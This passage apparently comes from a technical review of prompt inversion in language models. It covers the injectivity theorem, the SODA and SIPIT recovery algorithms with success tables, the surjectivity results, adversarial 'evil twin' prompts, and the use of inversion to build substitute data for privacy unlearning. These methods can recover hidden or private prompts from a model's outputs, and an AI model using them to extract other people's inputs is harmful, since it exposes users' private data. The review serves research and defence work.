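2. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts. For example, an attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore separate them with probability one.
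3. A gradient-descent step can't squeeze a region of positive volume into a set with none, so training almost surely keeps the prompts separate. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights and a finite number of gradient-descent steps of limited size. All 18 modern models the researchers surveyed use suitable activations. But the theorem covers plain and mini-batch gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with Adam, a more complicated variant. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Its result would fail if someone deliberately gave two tokens identical embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model.

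Tests on real models support the conclusion. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-token state in any of six models. The closest pairs the researchers examined were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

The theorem applies to the hidden state, but computing the probabilities from it normally loses no information. The log-odds are a linear function of the hidden state, so a suitable selection of them determines the hidden state up to a fixed linear map, as Nazir and colleagues show. Exact probabilities should therefore identify the prompt too, although probabilities rounded to a few digits might not.

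A unique answer can still be hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers prompts one token at a time by testing which token reproduces the next hidden state. On GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of about 28 seconds per prompt. However, it needs the hidden state at every position, and the researchers leave recovery from only the final state to future work.

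### Searching for the exact prompt

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, search for the prompt directly using the model's weights and the output distribution. Their algorithm, Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA), gives each position in the prompt a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. This makes the input continuous, so gradients can guide the search:

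1. Start with all scores at zero, which gives every token equal weight.
2. Run the model on the blended input and measure how far its output is from the target.
3. Adjust the scores with a modified version of Adam, then shrink them slightly towards zero.
4. Take the highest-scoring token at each position and run the model on that real prompt. Stop if its output matches the target.
5. Clear Adam's running averages every 50 steps, and restart from random scores every 1,500.

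Step 4 is essential because a blend of "cat" and "dog" might match a target that neither token can produce. Shrinking the scores also matters, since the success rate in the main test fell from 79.5% to 20.0% without it.

That test used prompts of one to ten random tokens and the full logits for one output token. The next-best method recovered 19.7% of the prompts, and a trained inverter only 3.9%. The 79.5% is an average over all ten lengths for TinyStories, a small model trained on children's stories. The table shows how quickly exact recovery falls for longer prompts:

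| Model | Vocabulary | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 50,257 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 95.9% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 85 million | 50,257 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 76.2% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 50,257 | 100.0% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 151,936 | 96.2% | 87.2% | 35.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
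| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 151,936 | 99.6% | 74.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two GPT-2 models are about equally hard to invert, although they differ in size. Skapars and colleagues conclude that prompt length and vocabulary matter more than the number of parameters. The evidence on length is strong, but the evidence on vocabulary is weaker because Qwen and GPT-2 differ in many other ways and the larger Qwen model was harder to invert than the smaller one.

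Natural text is easier to recover than random tokens. For TinyStories, the success rate was 95.7% on children's stories and 87.6% on Reddit comments. With 100 starting points, SODA recovered some natural prompts of up to 17 tokens.

#### How much of the output does the search need?

Skapars and colleagues also varied how much of the output SODA could use. These results are for TinyStories and random prompts of at most three tokens, with 1,000 search steps:

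| Logits known per output token | 1 output token | 3 output tokens | 25 output tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None, only the text | 0.7% | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Highest 1 | 1.6% | 6.4% | 43.8% |
| Highest 10 | 34.7% | 55.1% | 90.8% |
| Highest 100 | 91.8% | 98.6% | 94.9% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.2% |

The highest 100 logits are only 0.2% of the total, yet they work almost as well as the full list. This seems to conflict with Morris and colleagues' finding that an inverter needs nearly the whole distribution, probably because a trained inverter has to infer the prompt from the distribution alone. SODA can run the model on each candidate prompt, so it needs only enough logits to identify the right one. Longer prompts might require more logits, since there are many more candidates to tell apart.

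Every matching prompt SODA found using the full logits was the original, but 98.2% of the apparent matches it found using only one token of output text were wrong.

A failed search is harder to interpret, because the conclusion depends on how likely it was beforehand that a four-token prompt produced the output. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, and Skapars and colleagues suggest that a failure therefore gives 90% confidence that no such prompt produced the output. But if the probability that one did was 90% before the search, a failure lowers it only to about 47%.

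### What if no prompt produced the target?

All these methods start from an output that some prompt produced. A freely chosen target might have no matching prompt at all.

One obstacle is the limit on linear classifiers with more classes than features, which *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described for language models. The smallest GPT-2 computes 50,256 log-odds from only 768 hidden numbers. Many models also normalise the final hidden state, which confines it to the surface of an ellipsoid. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the resulting constraint on the outputs to identify the model that produced them.

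*Lost in Backpropagation* shows that even a model with two hidden dimensions can give the most probable token the right probability if its weights are suitable. However, for a model that is already trained, there may be no prompt that produces this probability.

Even among targets that the output layer can produce, almost none has a prompt that matches it exactly, because there are infinitely many targets and only finitely many prompts. Allowing some error helps if the target specifies only a few probabilities. Suppose each required log-odds value only has to fall within a window covering one hundredth of its usual range. If outputs were spread evenly, one prompt in $100^m$ would meet $m$ such conditions. With about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, a match would be likely for up to about 23 conditions, but not for 768. Real outputs aren't spread evenly, so an unusual target could be much harder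 to reach.

The finite number of prompts stops being an obstacle if the search can choose the embeddings directly, without requiring them to correspond to real tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a standard transformer can then produce almost any output from its last block. Their argument uses layers of the form

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

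where LN is a normalisation step that keeps its output within a fixed range. The function $f$ is continuous, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is bounded too. To reach a chosen output $y$, one needs an $x$ that satisfies $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution.

Jiang and Haghtalab used this freedom to make GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a news article published years after its training. They state that the theorem doesn't carry over to ordinary prompts. The final normalisation and output layer still limit which distributions the model can produce. A matching list of embeddings doesn't have to resemble any particular text either. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that an unrestricted input found from a model's output may look nothing like the original.

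### Can the answer stay close to a given prompt?

No published method seems to search for a prompt that produces a chosen distribution while staying close to a given prompt. SODA has an optional penalty that favours fluent text, but the penalty doesn't keep the prompt close to a given one.

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) start with a given prompt and search for another that leads to similar responses, by maximising the probability of 100 responses to the original. For "Describe the star formation process", they found a garbled string whose responses had a divergence of 4.4 from those of the original, compared with 16.3 for a natural paraphrase by GPT-4. Adding a penalty for unnatural text didn't improve the match.

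These results are compatible with the injectivity theorem because the divergences never reached zero. The theorem sets no minimum distance between the outputs of two different prompts, so those outputs can be close. If the tolerance is loose, meaningless prompts can therefore count as matches, as meaningless images can with an image classifier.

A reference could enter SODA as an extra penalty. If $w_{i,t_i}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the reference's token $t_i$, the penalty could be

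$$\mu\sum_i (1 - w_{i,t_i}).$$

For a real prompt, the sum equals the number of replaced tokens. Finding the best single-token change doesn't require a gradient, because a ten-token prompt for GPT-2 has 502,560 possible replacements, few enough to test them all. Changing two tokens gives about 114 billion combinations, which requires a guided search. A sensible first test would target only the log-odds between two answers, such as "yes" and "no".

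### Making substitute data for unlearning

Inversion can also help remove private information that a model has memorised. Most unlearning methods need the original private text, which may no longer be available. In *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use inversion to generate a substitute for that text.

They first train an inverter to recover text from a model's next-token probabilities. Next, they take sentences containing private details, replace the details with random ones, and run the model on the results. The inverter turns the model's outputs into synthetic private text, and another language model marks the sensitive tokens. Finally, they train a small set of added weights to minimise

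$$\alpha L_{\mathrm{context}} - \beta L_{\mathrm{private}},$$

where the two losses measure how badly the model predicts the ordinary and the sensitive tokens. This makes the private details less likely while preserving the surrounding language.

The researchers tested the method on Pythia models they had trained on ordinary text mixed with 500 private samples, each repeated 10 to 100 times. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

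| Version | Private text reproduced exactly | Private details revealed | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 21.40% | 24.76% | 7.02 |
| Unlearning with the real private text | 0.00% | 0.63% | 7.13 |
| Unlearning with the synthetic text | 0.00% | 1.00% | 7.23 |

The synthetic text worked almost as well as the real text. Marking the sensitive tokens mattered because raising the loss on whole sentences to get similar privacy in a smaller model drove its perplexity above 40,000.

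The method needs more data than its title suggests. Its published algorithm requires a training corpus for the inverter, and the sentence templates come from the private data. Someone with only the model's weights would need another source for both. The ablation study also doesn't include unlearning directly on the templates with random details, so it is unclear how much the inversion step adds.
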